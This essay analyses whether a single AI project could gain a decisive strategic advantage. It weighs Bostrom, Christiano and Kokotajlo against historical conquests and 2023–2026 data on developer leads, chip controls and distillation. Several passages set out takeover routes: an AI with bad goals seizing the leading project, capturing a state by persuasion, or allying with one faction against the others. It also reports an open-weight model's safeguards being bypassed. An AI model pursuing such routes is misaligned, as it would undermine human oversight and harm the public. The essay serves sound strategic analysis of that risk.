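Bostrom considered what restrains people in this position and asked whether it would also restrain a superintelligent AI. Most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and most states would not risk all their territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. An AI might value each additional unit of what it wants as highly as the one before. Both bets, as Bostrom states them, only break even on average, so such an AI would be indifferent to them. But if the chance of doubling rose to 51%, it would accept that bet, while nearly all people would still refuse.

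People also follow rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefit, or stop once they have enough. Many act as they think their job or position requires. They hesitate to do something irreversible when they cannot predict the result, and the history of revolutions gives them good reason to. Bostrom thought an AI might have no such rules and might see the consequences more clearly.

His most interesting argument is that anyone who joins a conspiracy risks becoming a victim of a later one. Suppose that 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could exclude the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the other 15. This risk gives potential conspirators a reason to keep to the existing rules. Hanson had made a similar point in 1994 about why short people do not rise up against tall people. A single AI with one set of goals would not have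 this problem, but a group of people controlling the AI would, unless they found a new way to bind themselves to an agreement.

Finally, a large enough technological lead would make domination possible with little effort or harm. Bostrom imagined a country that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, with no deaths and almost no damage. It might not even need to do that if its propaganda could persuade other populations to give up their weapons.

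This last argument is the strongest, because it applies to human governments too. The Americans of 1947 had no such button, so we can learn little from their restraint about what they would have done with one. The arguments about risk and rules are weaker, since they show only that an AI could lack human restraint. Its developers would presumably try to give it some, and their chance of success depends on how they train it. The conspiracy argument also assumes that the AI is a single agent, but copies of one model do not automatically share the same aims.

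### Christiano's objection

Grace invited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to give an alternative view of the chapter. He argued that new technologies do not usually give a small group a decisive advantage, because they spread throughout the world, or at least throughout a country or an alliance in wartime. In his view, a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its small size.

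The group would also have good reason to share its technology. A technology becomes more useful as more people use it, so the group would normally earn more by selling or leasing it. In a war it might fear helping the enemy, but it would still gain by sharing with allies, and Christiano expected at most a handful of competing alliances. Anyone who thinks AI will be different therefore has to explain why.

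Grace doubted that a project would find it hard to choose between selling and hoarding, because she expected one to be obviously better by then. She added that the inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret to try to seize power alone, even though writing must have seemed a promising way to speed up all further progress.

Christiano saw a sudden jump in productivity as the main reason Bostrom offers for treating AI differently. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

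The estimate is too low if outcompeting the world means producing as much as everyone else. World output in 2014 was about $80 trillion, so the team would have needed to become 80,000 times as productive. A 10,000-fold increase would have brought it to $10 trillion, an eighth of world output. Christiano acknowledged in a comment that such an increase would leave the team with only a modest fraction of the total. The figure of 10,000 is about right for a project that spends $8 billion a year. Bostrom similarly writes in a note that several billion dollars a year is four orders of magnitude below the world economy.

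Leading AI developers now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, which makes the necessary jump much smaller. World output has also grown, to about $120 trillion. We can convert the number of doublings needed for the jump into a time lead if we assume that the rest of the world is as productive as the runner-up.

| Annual budget | Increase needed to match world output | Doublings | Lead needed if capability doubles every year | Lead needed if it doubles every month |
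|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 120,000-fold | 16.9 | 17 years | 17 months |
| $10 billion | 12,000-fold | 13.6 | 14 years | 14 months |
| $50 billion | 2,400-fold | 11.2 | 11 years | 11 months |
| $100 billion | 1,200-fold | 10.2 | 10 years | 10 months |

If capability doubles once a year, Christiano is clearly right, because none of the six lags in Bostrom's table comes close to ten years. Some of those lags would be more than long enough if it doubled every month. A developer with $50 billion a year and a six-month lead would need capability to double about every 16 days.

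Spending a hundred times as much therefore reduces the lead needed by only about 40%, whereas halving the doubling time cuts it in half. The calculation also overstates the frontrunner's advantage, because it assumes that better AI multiplies everything the budget pays for. Much better software would not let a developer buy 2,400 times as much steel or electricity.

But a project might not have to match the whole world economy. A participant in the reading group argued that matching the armed forces of the northern hemisphere might be enough, or that the project could steal wealth faster than others produced it. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He was right in 2014, when a thousand times $1 billion was a little over half of world military spending. His reply no longer holds for the largest developers. World military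 spending was about $2.7 trillion in 2024, and a developer spending $50 billion would match that with a 54-fold increase.

Money is still a poor measure of military strength, since armies have weapons, bases and trained soldiers that took decades to accumulate. Christiano also thought that AI looked better suited to production than to war. He thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing everyone else's.

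The atomic bomb is a problem for this way of counting, because it shows that a project with a tiny budget compared with the world economy can still produce the one weapon that decides a war. Ord puts the cost of the American programme at $1.83 billion, which was nine days of the country's spending on the war. But the bombers, bases and army needed to use the bomb belonged to the United States as a whole, so the example shows how a small project can help a great power more than how it could replace one.

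Christiano allowed for something similar. If the world suddenly discovered that AI research capacity was worth far more than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. Its resources would have to become about 90,000 times as valuable relative to everyone else's, and the change would have to be unexpected, or others would have bought the same resources in advance. He thought this was not very likely, and that clearer public communication could make it even less likely.

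By the end of the exchange, Christiano and Bostrom held similar views. Christiano agreed that very fast progress would probably lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if progress was slower. They disagreed mainly about how likely such rapid progress was. Grace remarked that this was common, since many people who reject the idea that one project will dictate the future do so because they do not believe a project could overtake the whole world in less than a month.

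### How many people would be in control

Bostrom distinguished the number of people who build a superintelligence from the number whose wishes decide what it does. He thought a brain emulation would require a large project, whereas a small group, or conceivably one person, might take the last step to superintelligent AI, especially if earlier researchers had published most of what was needed.

The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, mostly construction workers and plant operators. The scientists answered to the army, which answered to the government, and Bostrom added that the government was ultimately accountable to American voters, then about a tenth of the world's adults. But the voters hardly controlled the project, since they did not know it existed until the government had dropped a bomb, and four years later they still did not know how many bombs the country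 had. A secret AI project in a democracy might likewise be accountable to the public only in name.

Grace pointed out that the people who run an AI project may not be the people who direct the AI. A company might sell versions of its AI to many organisations, each adapted to the buyer's goals. Together, these versions could be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because they would work for different and often competing owners. In one sense the company's AI would have taken over the world, but it would be acting for much of society. Grace noted that new technologies usually turn out this way.

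Her point is a good answer to anyone who infers a takeover from capability alone. It is less reassuring if the developer can alter or withdraw every copy at will. The buyers would then depend on the developer's goodwill, and the developer could make the copies act together again with one software update.

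## 2019 to 2021: Whether a lead survives when everyone speeds up

A faster takeoff makes a six-month lead more valuable only if the runner-up still needs six months to catch up. In September 2019, AI Impacts published an argument by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, that a long enough lead could last, but a few months later he found a serious mistake in it.

Kokotajlo was answering people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many companies and countries and no single winner. They often cited Paul Christiano, who thought the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted that forecast for the sake of argument, but still put the chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He feared that an AI with bad goals might take over from inside the leading project, but he did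 not expect a human group to use the advantage. He thought a project that kept control of its AI might instead help the United Nations ban unauthorised AIs.

### Thirty years ahead of the world

Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He expressed such advantages in Elo points, a chess rating in which a player with 400 more points than an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world in 1910.

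His best evidence comes from naval history, where steamships with iron hulls made the great fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. In March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden warships in one afternoon. The next morning it fought the Union's ironclad, the *Monitor*, to a draw. The *Virginia*'s enormous advantage lasted less than a day because the Union had been building an ironclad too.

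The German example is weaker. One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 depended on imported fuel and other supplies, and that the world of 1910 could not have provided enough of them. Its tanks might have run out of fuel before they conquered Europe. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have seized what it needed or reorganised its economy within a year or two, but he admitted he was no historian.

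Winning battles is also easier than ruling afterwards. In 2001 the United States invaded Afghanistan, where most heavy weapons were left over from the war of the 1980s. It drove the Taliban from power within months, but they returned to power twenty years later.

The claim that some state could have won a war against the world of 30 years earlier is still believable. But the 30-year figure applies to great powers, which already have a large share of the world's soldiers and factories. A company with a hundred-thousandth of the world's output would need a much longer lead.

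Kokotajlo then shortened the 30 years in proportion to the pace of change. If everything moves 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and at 100 times faster, 0.3 years (less than four months) should be enough. Leads of that length are common. Of the six lags between the Americans and the Soviets in Bostrom's table, five were at least four months and three were at least three years.

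### How a project might hoard its way ahead

The usual objection is that a project can pull far ahead only if it innovates faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project decides whether to publish its ideas or hoard them. Everyone can use published ideas, but only the projects that discover a hoarded idea can use it.

Suppose the rest of the world publishes 90 ideas a year, the frontrunner finds and hoards 10, and the runner-up finds and hoards 5. After five years, the frontrunner has 500 ideas and the runner-up has 475. The frontrunner's lead grows by five ideas every year, although it produces less than a tenth of all new ideas. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, the lead grows faster.

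So a frontrunner can stay ahead without outperforming the rest of the world, but only if it keeps its secrets and does without the money it could earn by selling them. Kokotajlo argued that it could do both for several years, because leaks and the pressure to make money would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with technology.

Leaks depend on people, who would still change jobs, gossip and spy at the usual pace even if technology advanced faster. Britain's laws failed to keep its early industrial machinery in the country because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out drawings and expertise. Kokotajlo thought a single AI project would be much easier to protect from leaks than a whole economy.

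The post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* led to a 2025 exchange between its author and a commenter who cited Kokotajlo's post. The commenter wrote that even if one country's economy ran at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take its products apart and copy them. The author replied that AI would speed up copying as much as inventing, and that copiers start with more clues than inventors. The commenter had assumed that only one side had advanced AI, and agreed that copying might speed up almost a hundredfold if both did. Kokotajlo's claim about leaks is therefore strongest for a project whose AI is already far better than everyone else's, and much weaker for one still trying to build that lead.

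Kokotajlo pointed out that AI companies already went years without a profit. He wrote that DeepMind was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year, and he thought a leading project could operate on such funding for about five years.

That is less safe in a fast-growing economy. The industrial economy grows about 3% a year. At 10 times that rate, it would be 4.5 times as large after five years, and a project on a fixed budget would have shrunk by the same factor relative to the world. At 100 times that rate, the economy would be over three million times as large. The project would need backers whose wealth grew as fast as the economy, and the richest backers would probably be those selling their technology.

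There are two fairly good ways around this. A company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as search engines do with their ranking methods. A government can also tax the whole growing economy and spend the money on a secret project. The second way makes hoarding look much more practical for a state than for a company.

Kokotajlo imagined that the leading companies would stop publishing their research early in the transition but keep using what everyone else published. In his scenario, the frontrunner starts a year ahead, and leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He wrote that six months would by then equal 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. This is an arithmetic slip, since six months at 10 to 100 times the speed equals 5 to 50 years. By his own standard of a 30-year lead, six months would be enough only if change were at least 60 times faster than in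 the Industrial Revolution.

The followers could also unite, sharing their research with one another and refusing the frontrunner access to it. Kokotajlo replied that this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few very able people talking face to face, while an embargo only has to stop goods. A large alliance would also find it harder to keep secrets from one company than the company would to keep secrets from the alliance. If the alliance did succeed, it would itself be a project with a decisive strategic advantage.

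His last point is correct, but in making it he concedes much to the other side. An alliance of most of the world would be close to the powerful cartel in Hanson's 2008 exception, and many people would find it less alarming than one company in control. The argument about able people also depends on ideas mattering more than hardware. If a project needs vast numbers of chips, the followers could hurt it with an ordinary embargo.

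### The mistake

In January 2021, Kokotajlo published *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), explaining that his earlier argument had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the lead is three years. If the rival speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give the project a lead of only 0.3 years.

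The table applies this to his 30-year standard, assuming that the industrial era produced 100 ideas a year.

| Pace of change | New ideas per year | Lead given by 300 hoarded ideas | Lead needed to take over | Hoarded ideas needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial era | 100 | 3 years | 30 years | 3,000 |
| 10 times faster | 1,000 | 0.3 years | 3 years | 3,000 |
| 100 times faster | 10,000 | 11 days | 0.3 years | 3,000 |

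As the pace increases, the lead a project needs and the lead it has shrink at the same rate. A project with 300 hoarded ideas has a tenth of what it needs at any pace, so speeding everything up doesn't help it unless it also hoards more ideas.

How much a general speed-up adds to a lead depends on where new ideas come from. If every project keeps its ideas to itself, the frontrunner's lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. They are 30 metres apart at 10 metres a second and 90 metres apart at 30 metres a second, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Bostrom's example of two projects six months apart works the same way.

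Kokotajlo compared public ideas to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If only 10% of the frontrunner's new ideas come from its own staff and 90% are public, the wind provides nine-tenths of the first car's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows a little, but the second car soon needs much less time to cover it. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

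He now thought his main argument pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion, and he advised the forum LessWrong to leave the post out of its review of the best writing of 2019. One reader disagreed because a gradual takeoff *can* still lead to a decisive advantage, as the title said. That is correct, but the post had also made this outcome look fairly likely, and the correction removes most of the reason to think so.

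### A project that makes much of the progress itself

The correction matters little for a project that produces a large share of all progress. Kokotajlo suggested that if one company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

The table's numbers allow a rough check of Kokotajlo's 30%. A project with 300 hoarded ideas needs another 2,700. If 1,000 new ideas appear each year, a project that finds 30% of them would need nine years, even if no rival hoarded anything. At 10,000 a year, it would need about 11 months. A project that finds only 10% would need 27 years at the slower pace and 2.7 years at the faster one. Kokotajlo's 30% is therefore plausible if change is about 100 times faster than in the industrial era, but too low if it is 10 times faster. If the runner-up hoards 20% of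 new ideas, a frontrunner that finds 30% gains on it only a third as quickly.

These calculations leave out how having more ideas helps a project find new ones, and they assume that the frontrunner's share stays the same. Kokotajlo listed several reasons it might rise. A project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, more customers may give it more data, and a large company can lobby for regulations that slow its competitors. The share of research that is public could also fall if the leading companies stop publishing, which would make the situation more like the example of the two cars without the wind.

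A major country could reach 30% more easily than a company could. In the discussion of the 2019 post, Christiano had already agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead". He thought such a power might eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less time as progress sped up. He remained doubtful about companies. For instance, a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for so much of the world's spending that he would call it a coalition of states.

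Kokotajlo was surprised by how much they agreed. He replied in the 2021 review that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company with better technology taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some "skullduggery", rather than through war. Usually, the company's own AI systems would have taken it over first.

If a company could capture a state by persuasion, it would need a much smaller lead, because it would only have to outwit one government and could then use that government's army. The necessary lead would also be much harder to measure, since nobody knows how many years of AI progress such persuasion would take.

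### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In the February 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo wrote about three European commanders who defeated far larger opponents in the early sixteenth century.

| Commander | European force | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 men, later about 1,000 | Aztec empire of several million people | Took the capital, Tenochtitlan |
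| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | Inca empire, which was larger | Took the capital, Cuzco; Spain had full control by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 men | Several states around the Indian Ocean | Took important ports |

Kokotajlo thought the European conquerors had better technology than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly better. Their guns were slow, many of the men died in battle, and some of the Spaniards gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour. He doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico. He attributed the rest of the Europeans' advantage to strategy and diplomacy, which they had practised on earlier expeditions. Pizarro, for example, kidnapped the Inca emperor much as Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage.

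Most of Cortés's army was Mesoamerican, which the usual story leaves out. On Oxford University Press's blog in 2021, David Carballo called it a "blatant falsehood" that 500 Spaniards had toppled the Aztec empire, because tens of thousands of Mesoamericans had fought, guided and translated. Kokotajlo's own figures support this, since he gives Cortés 80,000 to 200,000 local allies at the final siege, about 99% of the army.

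In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo treated the allies as part of the explanation. He described conquest as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. A conqueror can start small, and each victory attracts allies for the next battle. An AI might therefore not need an army of robots if it could advise one human faction and help it defeat the others.

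This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a conqueror must start with more power than everyone else combined. But the allies had their own aims, and winning a war alongside them did not settle who would rule. Another article on the Oxford University Press blog dates the start of the Spanish conquest to the day Tenochtitlan fell, when the empire was in fragments. Taking the emperor hostage did not secure Cortés's rule either, because he governed the city through him for only some months before its people rebelled and drove Cortés out with heavy losses.

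Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that the essay said too little about disease. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books. He had a fair case for withdrawing it for Cortés, who had captured the emperor and found his most important allies before smallpox arrived, but he should have kept it for Pizarro. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir, and two of the emperor's other sons had then fought a civil war that was only just ending when Pizarro came.

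Kokotajlo argued that even if disease had removed 90% of the Incas' strength, Pizarro would still have faced an enemy thousands of times larger than his own force. An epidemic also kills commanders and divides the survivors, though, so the death toll understates the damage. But civil wars are common even without epidemics, and an AI could wait for one.

Afonso is the best test of the three because disease played no part in his success. His enemies had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. Yet Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak*, argues that Europeans of this period had no general military superiority. He says they dominated the sea largely because Asia's great land powers cared little about fighting there, and that on land the Europeans mostly deferred to those powers. Afonso also failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, though Kokotajlo says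 he had completed his plan by that year.

Kokotajlo wrote that the conquistadors had few failures. When someone asked him about this after the talk, he could think mainly of expeditions that found nothing and starved. Europeans suffered more serious defeats elsewhere. The Asian Review of Books, reviewing Sharman's book, calls North Africa a "black hole" for the men and money of Portugal and the Habsburgs, and notes that the Omanis took the Portuguese fortress at Mombasa in 1698.

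The three cases are also poor evidence about short leads. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel, guns or horses, and might have needed many centuries to develop steel and guns on their own. Measured in time, the Spaniards' lead was enormous, though Kokotajlo calls their advantage modest because it did not make them invincible. Afonso did have a short lead, and he won a chain of ports without overthrowing the empires inland.

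Afonso's enemies also had some European help, from Greek mercenaries and a few Portuguese who had changed sides. The opponents of a leading AI project could probably get far more such help by buying the second-best AI.

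## 2023 to 2026: How far ahead the leading AI developers have been

Since 2023, the second-best AI has usually been a few months behind the best, at least among released models. Bostrom and Hanson had to infer how large a lead was likely from other technologies, but researchers can now measure leads directly.

### How to turn test scores into months

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to take its test score and count the time since a leader first scored at least as well.

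*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026 the best of them was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points on a common index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

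A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and neither Kimi's score nor Fable 5.1's changed over the next month.

The research group Epoch AI averages the lag over many days so that its estimate doesn't depend on any single one. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Because test scores contain random error, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule that required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months.

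The gap in points is much less informative. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead over China at 3%, a record low, according to 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese news report. On Raschka's index, Kimi's score two months later was 8% below that of the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The two figures come from different scales, and neither measures how long China would need to catch up.

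### Why the tests can mislead

Estimates of the lead depend heavily on which tests are used. By Raschka's method, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out in July 2026. On the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. A week later, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published an assessment of its hacking ability. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

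Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, or accidentally train it on text that contains the answers. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared 9 public tests with 8 whose questions are private. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, which suggests that estimates based on public tests understate the lag.

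Private tests have the opposite weakness, in that outsiders cannot check them. In a discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter uncharitably summarized a May 2026 US government evaluation as finding that US models do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run".

Followers can also seem to catch up because the leader already gets nearly everything right on a test and has no room to improve. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 tests that the company, which publishes a widely used index, now classes as legacy. Replacing old tests keeps an index useful for comparing new models, but it puts scores from different years on different scales. Raschka therefore used a separate index that the company built for comparisons over time.

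### The lags since 2023

Hacking ability is closer to what a takeover would need than most of the skills in a general index. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well on an Epoch AI index of this ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that summer by the British government's AI Security Institute, had found a slightly shorter lag.

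| Period | Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 (history) | Chinese behind American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| January 2023 to October 2025 (history) | Open behind closed models | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Most of 2025 (history) | Open behind closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 months | UK AISI |
| January to May 2026 | Open behind closed models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
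| Mid-2026 | Open behind closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| October 2026 | Open behind closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| 3 December 2026 | Open behind closed models | 3 months | Raschka |

Until 2025, the Chinese lag was longer than the open-weight lag partly because many of the best open-weight models were American. The timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) begins with Meta's Llama models, and Chinese releases dominate it only from 2025. The best open-weight model is now Chinese, so China as a whole is at most three months behind on Raschka's index, and less if a Chinese company has a better closed model. However, Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* describes the American advantage in coding agents as large and not obviously shrinking. Coding agents matter more here than most products because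 a project would use them to speed up its own research.

It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, shows the open-weight lag falling from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. But in the forum post that separated public from private tests, the gap was smallest in January 2025. Raschka's lags at release show little trend, at 71 days in July 2024, 130 days in January 2025, 95 days in July 2026 and 64 days in November.

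The top American developers are even closer together. We can estimate the gaps by applying Raschka's method to the scores Epoch AI published in spring 2026. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April, scored about the same as a model Anthropic had released 62 days earlier. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 eight days after Muse Spark, Google had already beaten its score 56 days earlier. The order at the top is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI table put Google's Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the later one put GPT-5.2 very slightly ahead because the estimates for the same models had changed.

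Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the four best models on Artificial Analysis's index were all closed. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader, so the top four must have been within three points of one another.

### How followers keep up

Hanson expected leads to stay small because human projects leak. AI developers leak in several ways, and they also sell or give away much of what a follower needs to catch up.

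Publication is the simplest route. Even a vague announcement helps rivals, because they learn that an idea works and is worth their money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, so this kind of copying leaves a lag of at least a few months, about what Raschka found.

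Researchers also change jobs and take what they know with them. This helps leaders as well as followers, and leaders can pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

A follower can also put millions of questions to a rival's model and train its own model on the answers, a practice loosely called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) this way, when about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of a model's reasoning skill. The essay's rough guess is that distillation makes a follower's computing power go several times further. A follower cannot use it to surpass the model it is copying, and a leader can stop it by no longer selling access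 to its best model.

Stealing the leader's weights would be the fastest way to close the gap. Weights can spread easily. In 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody put the weights online about a week later. But a thief would get only the current model, and would have to steal again or do their own research to keep up.

Finally, some developers publish their weights deliberately. Mostly the developers who are behind do this, because they gain users and attention and have less to lose. Anyone with enough hardware, including a government that has never trained a model, can then run a model only a few months behind the leader's.

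### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of catching up began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. These were the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and that the models did better when they had longer to think. It kept the details secret and hid most of the reasoning from users.

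On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, along with its weights and a paper explaining how to make it. The company had started with its earlier model, V3, given it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and adjusted it to make successful attempts more likely. During this training the model began to write longer answers and to go back over its mistakes. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, but the basic method did not depend on them.

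Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1 at 130 days behind when it was released, exactly the time since OpenAI released its first reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used for o1, though the o1 figure is a guess.

However, R1 had not fully caught up. It scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, while o1-mini scored 137 and the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024, scored 143. DeepSeek's May 2025 update scored 142, about level with o1, five months after o1's release. By then OpenAI had released o3, which scored 147.

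The method kept spreading after R1's release. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train much smaller models. One of these, which used about a fifth as many parameters at a time as R1, scored 93% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97%. On a test of graduate-level science it scored 49%, against R1's 72%, so the narrower skill was easier to pass on. Other Chinese companies also began releasing their models' weights, and Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models.

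R1 is good evidence for Hanson because reasoning models were an unusually large advance. Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since o1-preview, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Of recent ideas, this was the most likely to put its inventor far ahead, and it gave OpenAI a lead of about four or five months. But R1 is much weaker evidence about inventors who keep their work secret, because OpenAI was selling its reasoning model and had publicly explained roughly how it worked.

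### Hardware and export controls

Shulman's argument depends on one project acquiring a very large amount of hardware. No company is close to owning most of the world's AI chips. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each own a large share, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of what they use from companies that are also their competitors or investors. If a developer that rents its chips looked likely to take over the world, the chip owners would have a motive to cut off its access and could do so if they noticed in time.

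Shares can also change quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and two years later it trained Grok 4 with more than seven times as much computing as OpenAI used for GPT-5, according to speculative estimates by Epoch AI. But GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher, so the extra computing did not put xAI ahead.

No buyer has come close to cornering the chip supply, and even OpenAI's very large request for memory chips was only a target for 2029. Suppliers also have reasons to resist such a buyer. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, sells them to many competing customers and would lose its bargaining power if only one customer were left.

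Governments can affect the distribution of hardware more than any buyer can. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, which complied with the rules because its connections to other chips were slower. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, but in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip. Chinese developers can also smuggle chips or rent them in other countries.

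The controls have probably helped keep Chinese developers short of computing power. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI wrote that the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and quoted Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, who thought the gap might be "actually widening". Bloomberg Intelligence's record low in October does not fit Epoch AI's forecast well, though it may partly reflect tuning to public tests.

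Developers that spent ten times as much as their rivals have so far led by only months, a small advantage for so much extra hardware. Short leads are to be expected while followers can copy most of the leader's ideas. The same hardware might give a much larger lead to a developer that had stopped sharing its ideas.

### Leads that nobody outside can see

All these figures compare released models. A developer finishes a model some time before selling it, and may never sell it at all. If the leader typically holds a model back for four months and the follower for one, a public lag of three months means a real lag of six. In general,

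real lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

The known delays before public release vary. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It announced test results for a version of o3 in December 2024, almost four months before the public could use o3.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to trusted defenders because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. By September, these defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, then reported that Z.ai's open-weight model also had strong cyber abilities. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but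 a lead of about five months is close to what Barry found independently.

The Mythos case shows that a five-month lead can matter a great deal. Anthropic used its lead to help others repair their software, but a developer or government with other aims could have used it to break into their systems.

A joint statement of 5 December 2026 provides some more recent evidence of what unreleased models can do. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and are not affected.

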